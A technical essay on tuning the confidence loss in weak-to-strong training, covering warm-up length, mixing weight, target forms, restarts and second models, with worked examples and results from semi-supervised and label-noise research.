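Burns and colleagues made two passes over the data on their language tasks, so the warm-up, which took the first 20% of training, covered 40% of the first pass. The student saw the other 60% of examples only after $\alpha$ had reached its final value. The warm-up gave the student time to learn the task, but on those remaining examples the weak label came too late to overturn the student's answer by itself. Any correction had to come from what the student had learned on the first 40%.

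It also follows the same schedule for all examples. *SoftMatch* (2023) makes this point about semi-supervised training, where a ramp gives every unlabelled example the same weight at any time, so the pseudo-labels are no more accurate on average than in naive self-training. Under the confidence loss, the deadline varies with the supervisor's confidence but not with the student's progress. A student may have mastered short reviews after 5% of training and still be guessing on long ones after 20%.

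### Starting before the student has learned the task

An untrained student is often less accurate than its supervisor, as Goel and colleagues' students were on average. A new output layer can make its first answers even worse. Xu and colleagues added a randomly initialized layer to each pretrained model, so the student's first answers were close to guesses, however much the model had learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues instead initialized the output layer with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1", which may preserve more of what the model had learned.

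The student has little time to recover from such a start. On their two preference tasks, Xu and colleagues trained for one pass over 4,000 examples in batches of 16, or 250 updates. With a ramp over 20% of training and a final weight of 0.5, a weak label of 0.6 can no longer reverse a student's opposing prediction after about 17 updates, when the student has seen roughly 270 examples. With a final weight of 0.75, that happens after 11 updates. A learning rate that also warms up from zero makes this worse, because the student learns less from each of those updates.

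Researchers in semi-supervised learning faced this problem long before weak-to-strong training. In a draft of his 2013 paper on pseudo-labels, Lee kept the weight of the pseudo-labels in the loss at zero until epoch 100, then raised it linearly until epoch 600. He argued that the weight has to start at zero to make the pseudo-labels as close as possible to the true labels, and that too high a weight disrupts learning even on the labelled examples.

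*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) describes a method that runs each image through the network twice, with different random alterations, and penalizes any difference between the two outputs. Laine and Aila raised the weight of this penalty from zero over the first 80 epochs. If it rose too quickly, the network easily got stuck in a state where it no longer classified the images meaningfully, probably because a network that gives every image the same output incurs no penalty.

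The batch-median threshold that Burns and colleagues used should prevent this collapse, but it doesn't make the hardened predictions correct. The long ramps in the older work don't apply directly, because its image networks started from random weights. A pretrained student should need a far shorter ramp, though how much shorter is an open question.

### Starting after the student has copied the supervisor's errors

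A longer warm-up also has a drawback, because the student spends more time training almost entirely on weak labels. Burns and colleagues tracked accuracy during training on a ChatGPT reward-modelling task, in which the model predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, its accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels.

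To measure the lost performance, they compared the final student with the best checkpoint, chosen using ground truth. On the reward-modelling task, the best checkpoint's PGR was about 5 points higher. On the language tasks, it was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than at the checkpoint that agreed best with held-out weak labels. Stopping at that checkpoint therefore recovers only about a third of the gain from ideal stopping. These figures may be slightly too high, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value.

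The confidence loss removed much of this problem. For large gaps on the language tasks, ideal stopping beat stopping on weak labels by 15 points with plain finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss. So a ramp over 20% of training started the term early enough to prevent most of the damage on those tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether a shorter ramp would have prevented more of it or entrenched more of the student's own errors.

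The confidence term also makes a mistake permanent if it starts after the student has copied that mistake from the weak labels. Suppose the correct answer is "no", the weak label is 0.8, and the student's prediction has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 during the warm-up. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the target is now 0.9. No mixing weight brings the student back, because the weak label and the student's own answer both favour "yes". Delaying the term therefore shifts the errors it preserves from mainly the student's own to mainly those copied from the weak labels.

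### Whether students learn the correct labels first

There is a good time to start the confidence term if the student learns from the correct labels before it copies the wrong ones. Many studies have found that neural networks tend to learn in this order. Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that networks often learn structure shared across examples before they memorize individual ones, and Li and colleagues (2020) used the same idea to justify stopping training early when some labels are wrong.

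*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves a version of this for a simplified model of weak-to-strong training. When data is plentiful, the student with high probability reaches a point where it fits every correct weak label and no wrong ones, so all its answers on the training data are correct. The theorem does not involve a confidence term, but one that started at that point would reinforce only correct answers.

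The bound on this moment is a number of updates, which shrinks as the learning rate rises and does not depend on the length of the run. A warm-up defined as a percentage of training is therefore hard to transfer to a run of a different length. If a researcher collects ten times as many examples and keeps the ramp at 20%, the student makes ten times as many updates before $\alpha$ reaches its final value, and it may have copied many of the supervisor's errors by then.

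Recent work on images suggests that late training does not always do harm. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 randomly labelled pictures of cars. Smaller and shallower networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the labels on the cars. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and stopping early brought no visible benefit. The result also held when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová prove that either outcome is possible for a simpler kind of model, depending on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that can fit individual labels.

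Laine and Aila had already found that a network can resist random label errors when it also trains on its own predictions. They randomized some of the labels in a dataset of house-number photos and used an average of the network's earlier outputs as an extra target. Accuracy barely fell with half of the labels random and stayed above 90% with 80% random, whereas under ordinary training it fell quickly.

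Both results concern random errors, which, unlike a weak supervisor's errors, have no pattern for the network to apply to new images. The reward-modelling runs are therefore better evidence about weak labels, and in those runs accuracy fell most clearly where the gap between the models was large. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even without the confidence term, so student size helps somewhat. A late start is still risky for a large student whose supervisor makes systematic mistakes.

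### What researchers have tested about the length

Little of the evidence compares different warm-up lengths. Arazo and colleagues trained their image classifiers on correct labels alone for 10 epochs before introducing pseudo-labels, in runs of 400 epochs. Longer warm-ups on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave errors in the same range. For a dataset of house-number images, they used 150 epochs of warm-up and another 150 of training, so that pseudo-labelling would start from good predictions and converge reliably. More warm-up apparently made no difference on CIFAR-10 once the network had learned the basics, but the time needed to learn them varied a good deal between datasets.

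A long warm-up was also safer in that setting than it would be in weak-to-strong training, because Arazo and colleagues warmed up on correct labels and the network had no supervisor's mistakes to learn. In the half-moon experiment of Wen and colleagues, extra pseudo-labels helped most when added early. This likewise supports giving the student good outside labels at the beginning, but it does not show how long to keep relying on labels that are only partly right.

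For weak-to-strong training, the closest thing to a test comes from Xu and colleagues, who ramped up the confidence weight over 20%, 50% or 100% of training, to a final value of 0.5 or 0.75. By the formula above, a weak label of 0.8 can no longer outweigh the student's opposing prediction after 10% of training in the fastest of these six settings, and after 75% in the slowest.

However, Xu and colleagues report only the best of the six settings for each pair of models, so their results don't show which length worked better. Choosing the best of six also favours the confidence loss over plain finetuning, which had no settings to choose from. Even so, on the harmlessness data the best setting usually fell slightly short of plain finetuning, so no ramp made the term worthwhile for most pairs. On Amazon product reviews, the best setting beat plain finetuning with all three pairs, but only by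 0.3 to 0.6 points on 1,000 test reviews.

Anyone who repeats the sweep should check the direction of the ramp. The formula that Xu and colleagues print applies the rising weight to the weak label, so a student trained with it would begin by learning only from its own answers, the opposite of a warm-up. This is most likely a notation error, because they say they follow Burns and colleagues.

Burns and colleagues report no tests of other lengths, either in their description of the loss or in their list of methods they tried and dropped. Their 20% worked in their runs, but nobody appears to have shown that it is the best setting. Published weak-to-strong experiments also don't show whether holding the weight at zero before ramping it up, as in Lee's schedule, works better than ramping from the first update, or how the length affects how many of the student's own errors become entrenched. These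 choices matter less when the final weight is low, because at the 0.2 that Yao and colleagues used, all but the least confident weak labels can overturn the student's answer at any point in training.

### Finding the moment in a particular run

There is no tested default, so the best guide is a trial run with plain finetuning and a few saved checkpoints. Wen and colleagues say their own method should ideally rely on outside labels until the model's predictions become more accurate, but that the exact switching point is hard to find. Auditing several checkpoints can at least locate it roughly.

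Suppose the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no examples, and the student's checkpoints look like this:

| Share of training | Only the student right | Only the supervisor right | Student's share of disagreements won | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 200 | 47% | 680 |
| 10% | 170 | 130 | 57% | 740 |
| 30% | 150 | 70 | 68% | 780 |
| 60% | 110 | 50 | 69% | 760 |
| 100% | 80 | 40 | 67% | 740 |

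At the start of training, the supervisor is right in most of its disagreements with the student, so the confidence term would do harm. After 10% of training, the student is right more often than its supervisor, but waiting until 30% removes another 60 of the student's own errors and adds only 20 copied from the supervisor. After that, the student copies mistakes faster than it corrects its own. At 60%, it is right in a slightly larger share of disagreements than at 30%, but its score is lower because it has given up many of its correct objections along with its wrong ones. The best checkpoint for starting the term is therefore the one where the number of disagreements in which the student is right exceeds the number in which the supervisor is right by the most.

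To compare two checkpoints, a trusted person only needs to label examples on which the student's answer changed. Between the 30% and 60% checkpoints, the student in this example corrected 20 wrong answers and changed 40 right answers to wrong ones. If no other answers changed, about 30 labels drawn from those 60 examples would usually be enough to show that the later checkpoint is worse. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more labels, so it is easier to distinguish a start at 10% from one at 30% than a start at 25% from one at 30%.

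The timetable formula then gives the ramp length. If a typical weak label is 0.8 and its deadline should fall at 30% of training, the ramp must cover 40% of training with a final weight of 0.5, or 60% with a final weight of 0.75. The trial run should use the same learning rate and amount of data as the real run.

When nobody can provide labels, changes in the student's own predictions may offer a rough signal. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, count how many training examples get a different predicted class from one epoch to the next:

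$$\text{PC}_t = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,t} \neq \hat y_i^{\,t-1}\big]$$

Here $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the predicted class of example $i$ after epoch $t$. The count falls while the network learns from the correct labels. It rises once the network begins to fit the wrong ones, which also makes its predictions on correctly labelled examples less stable. Yuan and colleagues smooth the count over several epochs and stop at its first minimum. On seven image datasets and one text dataset, this checkpoint scored within one percentage point of the best checkpoint in the run. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels corrupted at random, it reached 81.6%, compared with 80.3% when they set aside 5% of the data to choose the checkpoint.

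The minimum of the count was used to stop training, but it could also mark when to start the confidence term. A language model that makes only two passes over its training data has too few epochs to compare, so the count would have to come from a fixed set of examples that the student answers every few dozen updates. The minimum is visible only after the count starts to rise, so the researcher would save checkpoints, return to the one at the minimum and switch on the term from there.

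This use is untested and could fail in two ways. A student might adopt a supervisor's systematic mistakes without the burst of changed answers that random labels cause. A falling learning rate also makes predictions settle whether or not they are correct, which could hide the rise in the count. Even a small audit of the chosen checkpoint is therefore more useful than a clear minimum in the count.

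## Choosing how much weight the student's own answers get

The warm-up determines when the student's answers become hard to change, but how many become hard to change depends on the final mixing weight. In the one-example calculation, with a final weight of 0.75, every mistake that survives the warm-up lasts until the end of training. A longer warm-up gives the supervisor more time to correct mistakes before that point but doesn't help afterwards. With a final weight of 0.25, the supervisor can still overturn the student's answer on the last update if it gives a different answer more than 67% probability.

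### Less noise in exchange for less signal

In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) worked out the tradeoff in choosing such a weight for self-distillation, a method closely related to the confidence loss. One model learns from noisy labels, and a second model of the same design then learns from a blend of those labels and the first model's predictions. The weight on the predictions, $\xi$, corresponds to the mixing weight $\alpha$.

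Their clearest result is for linear regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large coefficients. The problem splits into separate directions in the data. Each direction has a number $c$, which is small if the inputs vary a lot along it and large if they barely vary. The second model keeps the following fraction of what the labels contain along that direction:

$$\frac{1}{1+c}\left(1-\frac{\xi c}{1+c}\right)$$

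The fraction applies to both the true signal and the label noise. When $c$ is 1, the first model keeps 50%. The second keeps 37.5% when $\xi$ is 0.5 and 25% when $\xi$ is 1. When $c$ is 0.1, the first keeps 91%, and the second still keeps 83% when $\xi$ is 1. Training on a model's own predictions therefore filters out whatever the data support only weakly, including some true patterns as well as noise.

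How much filtering pays depends on the noise. For a single direction with $c=1$ and a true coefficient of 1, their formula for the best weight reduces to

$$\xi^* = \frac{2(\rho-1)}{\rho+1}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the label noise divided by $\lambda$. The best weight is 0 when $\rho$ is 1, 0.5 when it is 5/3, 1 when it is 3 and 1.5 when it is 7. A weight above 1 pushes the model away from the labels it was given. However, $\rho=1$ is also the point at which the penalty itself has its best value, so in this small case the model's own predictions only make up for a penalty that is too weak. Das and Sanghavi prove that with several directions, mixing sometimes beats the best penalty and sometimes adds nothing.

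They tested the idea on images by training only the output layer of a pretrained network, with half of the labels wrong. The wrong labels were random on Caltech-256, while on Food-101 each one came from a class that the network easily confuses with the correct one. The table gives the second model's gain in accuracy over the first, in percentage points.

| Weight on own predictions | Caltech-256 | Food-101 |
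|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.0 | 1.9 |
| 2.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

When no labels were wrong, a weight of 1 lowered accuracy by up to 0.4 points. The model's own predictions should get more weight as the labels get noisier, but the gain was much smaller on Food-101, where the label errors are probably more like a weak supervisor's.

These high weights do not carry over to $\alpha$. The first model's predictions are soft and stay fixed while the second model learns, so the second model learns from a mistake in them only once. Under the confidence loss, the targets change as the student's answers change. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) study a linear classifier that relearns from its own predictions many times. It uses the original labels only in the first round,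 which amounts to a weight of 1 on its own predictions from then on. With plenty of data and 40% of the labels flipped, three rounds brought the classifier close to what it would have learned from correct labels. With too little data for the amount of noise in the inputs, a heavily regularized version ended in random guessing if the rounds continued indefinitely. The useful signal peaked in the first few rounds while the uncertainty kept growing, so stopping at the peak worked nearly as well as tuning every setting.

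### Constant, rising and falling weights

In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) gave the network's own answer a constant weight. Their "hard bootstrapping" loss, which is almost exactly the confidence loss, trains a network on a blend of the given label and the class it currently rates most probable. Their "soft" version replaces that class with the network's probabilities. They corrupted the labels of handwritten digits with a rule that always turned a given digit into the same wrong one. The hard version worked best with a weight of 0.2 and clearly beat ordinary training. The soft version worked best at 0.05 and helped only a little. On a set of faces labelled by emotion, ordinary training reached 85.3% accuracy, the soft version 85.6% and the hard version 86.8%.

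At a weight of 0.2, a label of 0 or 1 can always overturn the network's answer on a single yes-or-no example, so the gain cannot come from locking answers in place. It more likely comes from weakening the pull of wrong labels. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the label is wrong, the extra term reduces the push on the logit from 0.9 to 0.7. If the label is correct, the push is 0.1 with or without the term. The term also weakens correct labels on examples the network gets wrong, but it helps overall if the network is right in most of its disagreements with the labels.

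Reed and colleagues started from a network already trained on the labels alone, so the weight on its own answers was in effect zero at first and constant afterwards. They warned that a learner too sceptical of its labels could become "a delusional agent", and suggested varying the weight over time as future work. Burns and colleagues and Xu and colleagues later increased the weight during training. None of the three groups reports a weight that rises and later falls.

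According to the one-example calculation, lowering the weight on the student's own answers can reverse an early mistake. If the weak label is 0.8 and the student wrongly leans to "no" when the weight passes 0.375, raising the weight to 0.75 makes the student's prediction settle at 0.2. If the weight then falls to 0.25, the target becomes 0.6, and the prediction rises past 1/2 and ends at 0.85. As the weight falls, weak labels regain their influence in the reverse of the order in which they lost it, starting with the most confident.

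After dropping from 0.4 to 0.2, the student needs six updates to cross 1/2 instead of three. Lowering the weight in the last few steps of training may therefore be too late. Lowering it also exposes the student's correct answers to the supervisor's confident mistakes again, because the arithmetic is the same whichever of them is right. A falling weight makes sense if the student needs protection from those mistakes mainly while it is first learning the task. But a low constant weight gives the same final balance without first pushing the student down to 0.2, and Reed and colleagues at least tested one.

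### Hardened, soft and product targets

The form of the student's own target matters as much as its weight. Suppose the weak label is 0.8, the student predicts 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the forms that use it. For each form, the table shows the first target and where the student's prediction would end up after repeated updates on this one example, if each update treats its target as a constant.

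| Form of target | First target | Student's final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weak label blended with the hardened prediction | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weak label blended with the soft prediction | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Product of the two probabilities, rescaled | 0.63 | Approaches 1 |
| Geometric mean of the two, rescaled | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A soft target only slows the student's movement toward the weak label. The slope of the loss is $(1-\alpha)(f-w)$, so the student still ends at that label. A soft target therefore neither entrenches the student's mistakes nor protects its correct answers.

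If the gradient also passes through the target, the student's own term in Reed and colleagues' soft loss becomes an entropy penalty, which pushes the student away from 1/2 toward the answer it already favors. With a weak label of 0.8, this version can trap the student in a wrong "no" only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.73, compared with 0.375 for the hardened version. Unlike hardening, it also responds differently to a near-guess than to a firm answer. At $\alpha = 0.75$, a student that starts below about 0.33 settles near 0.14, while one that starts at 0.4 ends up agreeing with the supervisor.

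Burns and colleagues tried the product in preliminary experiments. It multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the target here is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. The product consistently beat plain finetuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss, and the geometric mean gave no improvement. One advantage they note is that the product does not depend on the rest of the batch, so it might suit tasks in which the model generates text.

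The last column of the table suggests why both fell short. The geometric mean has the same endpoint as plain finetuning. The product always favors the supervisor's preferred answer more than the student currently does, so training on it corrects the student's errors but eventually makes the student copy the supervisor's errors too, with more certainty than the supervisor had. A confident student avoids this for a while only because its predictions change slowly. At a prediction of 0.01, the product pulls the logit up by 0.03, compared with 0.79 under plain finetuning.

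In theory, something very like the product is the best possible target. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, asked how a linear classifier should combine its own predictions with labels that are flipped at random with probability $p$. In their main model, the best target has log-odds

$$\hat y\,\log\frac{1-p}{p} + s\,y + \log\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the given label (+1 or −1), $y$ is the classifier's score for the example, $s$ converts that score into log-odds, and $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the two classes. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. The classifier's own term grows on average as the classifier improves, which is an argument for a weight that rises with accuracy rather than with training time.

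Multiplying the odds from the label and the student's prediction is correct only if the two are independent. Javanmard and colleagues make them independent by subtracting from each score the part that came from the example's own previous target. Burns and colleagues describe no such correction, and their student trains on the weak labels throughout. If a student has only copied a weak label of 0.8, multiplying the odds counts that label twice and gives a target of 0.94.

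With 45% of the labels flipped, ten rounds of a practical version raised accuracy on photos of two noodle soups from 58.1% to 76.6%, while retraining only on the classifier's own hard labels reached 62.6%. On medical images, the practical version raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.4%, and retraining on hard labels reached 68.1%. These figures are averages of three runs. The labels were flipped at random, so the results show little about systematic errors.

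Javanmard and colleagues also conclude that retraining improves a poor model but can make a good one worse. By their formula, retraining never hurts a model whose accuracy comes only from initial training on the noisy labels. It can only hurt a model that starts out more accurate than the noisy labels and retraining together can keep it, and a strong pretrained student could well be such a model.

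### Training only where the two agree

Another option is to leave out examples where the model's prediction disagrees with the given label when retraining. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, using labels that had been randomized to protect privacy. Accuracy rose by 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and by 11.7 points for a small BERT language model that sorted news articles.

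In the audit example, this filter would keep the 700 of 1,000 examples on which Student A and its supervisor agree, and 600 of those labels (86%) are right. For Student B it would keep 660, of which 480 (73%) are right. Both figures are above the supervisor's 70%, even though Student B's own answers are right only 60% of the time. The filter therefore protects against a student that is usually wrong when it disagrees with its supervisor. It is a cautious choice when an audit is impossible, but it discards the 200 examples on which Student A could have corrected its supervisor and keeps all the mistakes they share.

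### What a few correct labels in every batch can do

The clearest controlled test of how to limit confirmation bias is still the 2019 study by Arazo and colleagues, although it used small image networks that started from random weights. They trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, with correct labels for some images and the network's own soft pseudo-labels for the rest. They then added two remedies, separately and together:

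- **A minimum number of labelled images.** Every batch of 100 contains at least 16 images with correct labels.
- **Mixup.** The network trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "truck", which discourages extreme confidence.

The table gives the validation error in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
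|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, a random batch contains about one labelled image, so the pseudo-labels dominate the loss. Each remedy alone removed roughly a third of the error, and together they removed about three quarters. With 4,000 labels, a random batch already contains about nine labelled images, and setting a minimum number per batch added little by itself.

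Requiring more correct labels per batch sometimes increased the error. With mixup and 500 labels, the error was 13.14% with a minimum of 8 correct labels per batch, 14.58% with 32 and 19.40% with 64. At 64, the network probably trained on the same few labeled images too often and on too few of the others.

Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. For the $M_t$ images that the network gets wrong in epoch $t$, with $C$ classes and $h_c(x_m)$ as the probability it gives to class $c$, the measure is

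$$r_t = -\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M_t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log h_c(x_m)$$

The measure of certainty is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, at 2.30 for ten classes. It is 2.76 if the network gives a wrong class 55% and each other class 5%, and 4.15 if the split is 91% and 1%. During plain pseudo-labelling, certainty on wrong predictions rose sharply. Mixup lowered it, and with 500 labels, requiring a minimum number of labelled images in each mini-batch lowered it slightly further. The set of wrongly classified images changes from epoch to epoch, so certainty can rise partly because the network corrects its less certain mistakes and the more certain ones remain.

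A sweep of two other settings comes closest to testing how strongly to reward confidence. The loss included an entropy penalty, which rewards confident predictions, and a class-balance term, which discourages the network from giving every image the same label. The table shows the error with 500 labels and both remedies.

| Class-balance weight | Entropy weight 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
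| 0.1 | 22.94 | 29.64 | 60.76 | 83.96 |
| 0.4 | 20.92 | 12.88 | 17.62 | 38.40 |
| 0.8 | 23.50 | 13.68 | 14.72 | 25.92 |
| 2 | 31.30 | 14.80 | 14.62 | 23.40 |

Raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the error in every row but the first, and a weight of 2 gave a higher error than 0.4 or 0.8 in every row. With a weak class-balance term, the largest entropy weight left the network close to the 90% error of random guessing. Burns and colleagues rewarded their students for probabilities far from 0.5, and also got negative results when the classes were very uneven or when they left out the batch-median threshold. With 4,000 labels, the error of Arazo and colleagues' network stayed between 6.9% and 8.8% in all but one of these settings. The strength of the confidence term matters more when there are fewer correct labels.

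Including correct labels in every batch gives the student some targets that are right and that its own answers never alter. Lowering $\alpha$ can't do this, because a weak label is still mixed with the student's own answer and may itself be wrong, so a lower $\alpha$ strengthens the supervisor's mistakes along with its corrections. If 16 examples in each batch carried only weak labels from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, about 5 of those labels would be wrong, often in the same way. Someone with a few hundred trusted labels could put some into every batch but should hold the rest back for testing, because a student's score on examples it has trained on is a poor measure of its accuracy on others.

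### Setting the final weight from an audit

The one-example calculation gives a starting value for $\alpha$ from an audit. Sorting the trusted labels by the supervisor's confidence in its answer shows the confidence $w^*$ below which the student is right in most disagreements and above which the supervisor is. The formula behind the warm-up deadlines then gives the weight that lets the student keep its answer only below that point, $\alpha = 1-1/(2w^*)$. The weight is about 0.29 if $w^*$ is 0.7, and 0.44 if it is 0.9. If the supervisor is usually right in disagreements even where it is close to guessing, the weight should be 0. If the student is usually right at every level of the supervisor's confidence, a weight of 0.5 or more is reasonable. Burns and colleagues got large gains at such weights, which suggests that this was often true of their largest students.

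The rule is untested and leaves out the effect of other examples, which can make lower weights useful, as in Reed and colleagues' experiments. It also needs enough labels at each level of confidence, perhaps 100 in each of three groups. The weight it gives is best used as the centre of a small sweep, such as 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5, keeping the deadlines for the weak labels the same as far as possible. Liu and colleagues had to tune the weight over a range from 0.2 to 0.8 for a single dataset, so a value that worked elsewhere is a poor substitute for tuning. The method for comparing two checkpoints also works for choosing between the finished students.

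## Restarts, second models and outside checks

The warm-up and the mixing weight control how much the student's own answers count, but they don't change where the labels come from. Researchers have tried other sources, from a fresh copy of the student to a program that recomputes each answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that a training signal becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A new source of labels can correct one of the student's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

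### Fresh copies of the student

In a restart, the trained student relabels the training examples, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns from the new labels. If the student has become more accurate than its supervisor, the new labels are better than the old ones. EleutherAI adds that even a copy that reproduced the new labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. It tested the idea on 21 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. After two rounds of relabelling, the copies were not consistently better than the first student.

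A restart can deepen a mistake under EleutherAI's default loss, which included the confidence term with $\alpha$ at 0.5. In the earlier example, where the correct answer is "yes" and the weak label is 0.8, the first student stays at 0.4, which becomes the new label. The fresh copy has the same pretrained weights, so it also starts at 0.4, and its target is half of 0.4 plus half of 0, or 0.2. A second round of relabelling lowers the prediction to 0.1. Relabelling discards the weak label of 0.8, which was the only evidence against the mistake. Without the confidence term, the copy would stay at 0.4, as wrong as before.

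Restarting with a fresh copy of the student can remove mistakes that arose by accident in one run, for example from the order of the examples or a randomly initialized output layer. The copy may not repeat such a mistake if similar examples have correct labels. But it starts with the same pretraining biases as the first student. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student would settle on whatever pattern is easiest for it to learn, whether or not that pattern is related to the task.

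The case for restarts is stronger in older work on images. Curriculum labelling (Cascante-Bonilla et al., 2021) retrains the network from scratch in each round of pseudo-labelling, so an old mistake can return only through the labels. *Combating Confirmation Bias* (2023) describes methods of this type, which also adjust the confidence threshold during training.

*Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization* (2022) uses these restarts and also splits the unlabelled images into two fixed halves. A network trained on one half labels the other, so it never labels an image it has just trained on. A language model could use the same split, but Goel and colleagues' students returned to their initial answers more often on new examples. Labels made this way might therefore contain more of the mistakes from pretraining.

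EleutherAI also tried taking labels from the student before any finetuning. It used the weak labels to train simple classifiers on the pretrained model's internal activations, then trained the student on the classifiers' predictions. These labels cannot contain mistakes from the student's early finetuning. But they gave poor results on many datasets and did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

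The same experiments give weak support to the confidence loss, which beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the loss made no difference, that many wins would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But a paired t-test, which accounts for the size of the differences, gives p = .135, and a test based on their ranks gives p = .079. The confidence loss therefore probably trailed by more on the five datasets where it did worse than it typically led by on the others. EleutherAI estimates that its models are in a size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so neither this result nor the restart result is a good guide to larger students.

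### Averaged teachers

An averaged teacher replaces the student's latest answer with the answer of an average over its recent versions. Tarvainen and Valpola's mean teacher, once a standard method for image classifiers, has the same architecture as the student. After each update, its parameters $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta'_t = m\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-m)\,\theta_t$$

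The decay $m$ is slightly below 1. The student learns from the correct labels it has and learns to match the teacher's predictions on all the images.

*CLS* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the mean teacher reached 69.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, against 51.3% for ordinary pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labels, the figures were 91.2% and 84.6%. The two methods differ in more than the averaging, so these gaps are an upper estimate of what averaging contributes.

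Averaging smooths out mistakes that come and go between updates, but it does not remove a mistake that the student makes steadily, because every version in the average makes it. Averaging also delays corrections. With $m$ at 0.99, half of the average comes from versions more than 69 updates old, and 69 updates is over a quarter of a 250-update run like those of Xu and colleagues. Yao, Shen and colleagues argue that forcing current predictions to match the average can let errors accumulate and become irreversible.

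### Second networks

Their own method, cross-labelling, trains two networks of the same design at once, from different random weights. Each network learns from its own pseudo-labels and from those of the other, but they exchange only confident labels. The measure of confidence is

$$w = 1-\frac{H}{\log C}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction and $C$ the number of classes. It is 0 for an even spread over the classes and 1 for complete certainty. The networks exchange labels with $w$ above 0.85, which on a yes-or-no task would mean a prediction about 98% sure.

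Adding the exchange of labels to an otherwise identical method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 points with 40 labeled images, 0.6 points with 250 and 0.3 points with 4,000. The gain with 40 labeled images is smaller than the spread between runs. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison showed gains of between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

During training, the two networks' pseudo-labels became more and more alike, although their weights stayed well apart. Some of that is harmless, since two accurate networks have to agree on most images. But it means that a difference in weights is no guarantee of a difference in mistakes. Suppose both networks get a share $e$ of yes-or-no examples wrong, and their similarity on the measure $\kappa$ used by Goel and colleagues is known. The share of one network's mistakes that the other also makes is

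$$e+\kappa(1-e)$$

When $e$ is 20%, the second network repeats 20% of the first one's mistakes if $\kappa$ is 0, 60% if it is 0.5 and 92% if it is 0.9. When $\kappa$ is 0.9, the second network can supply a correct label for only 8% of the first one's mistakes, and exchanging labels makes the two networks more alike.

Two copies of one pretrained language model would start out much more alike than two randomly initialized image networks. A second copy could correct chance errors from later training but very few errors from pretraining. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, so a model from another company is a better choice.

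Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, used a teacher that learns from the results of its teaching. The teacher labels a batch of images, the student makes one update on those labels, and the student's loss on a batch with correct labels then determines how the teacher changes. In symbols, the teacher's parameters $\theta_T$ minimize

$$L_{\text{labelled}}\big(\theta_S-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_S} L_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta_T,\theta_S)\big)$$

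where $\theta_S$ are the student's parameters and $\eta$ is its learning rate. If a pseudo-label makes the student worse on the correctly labelled images, the teacher becomes less likely to give it again.

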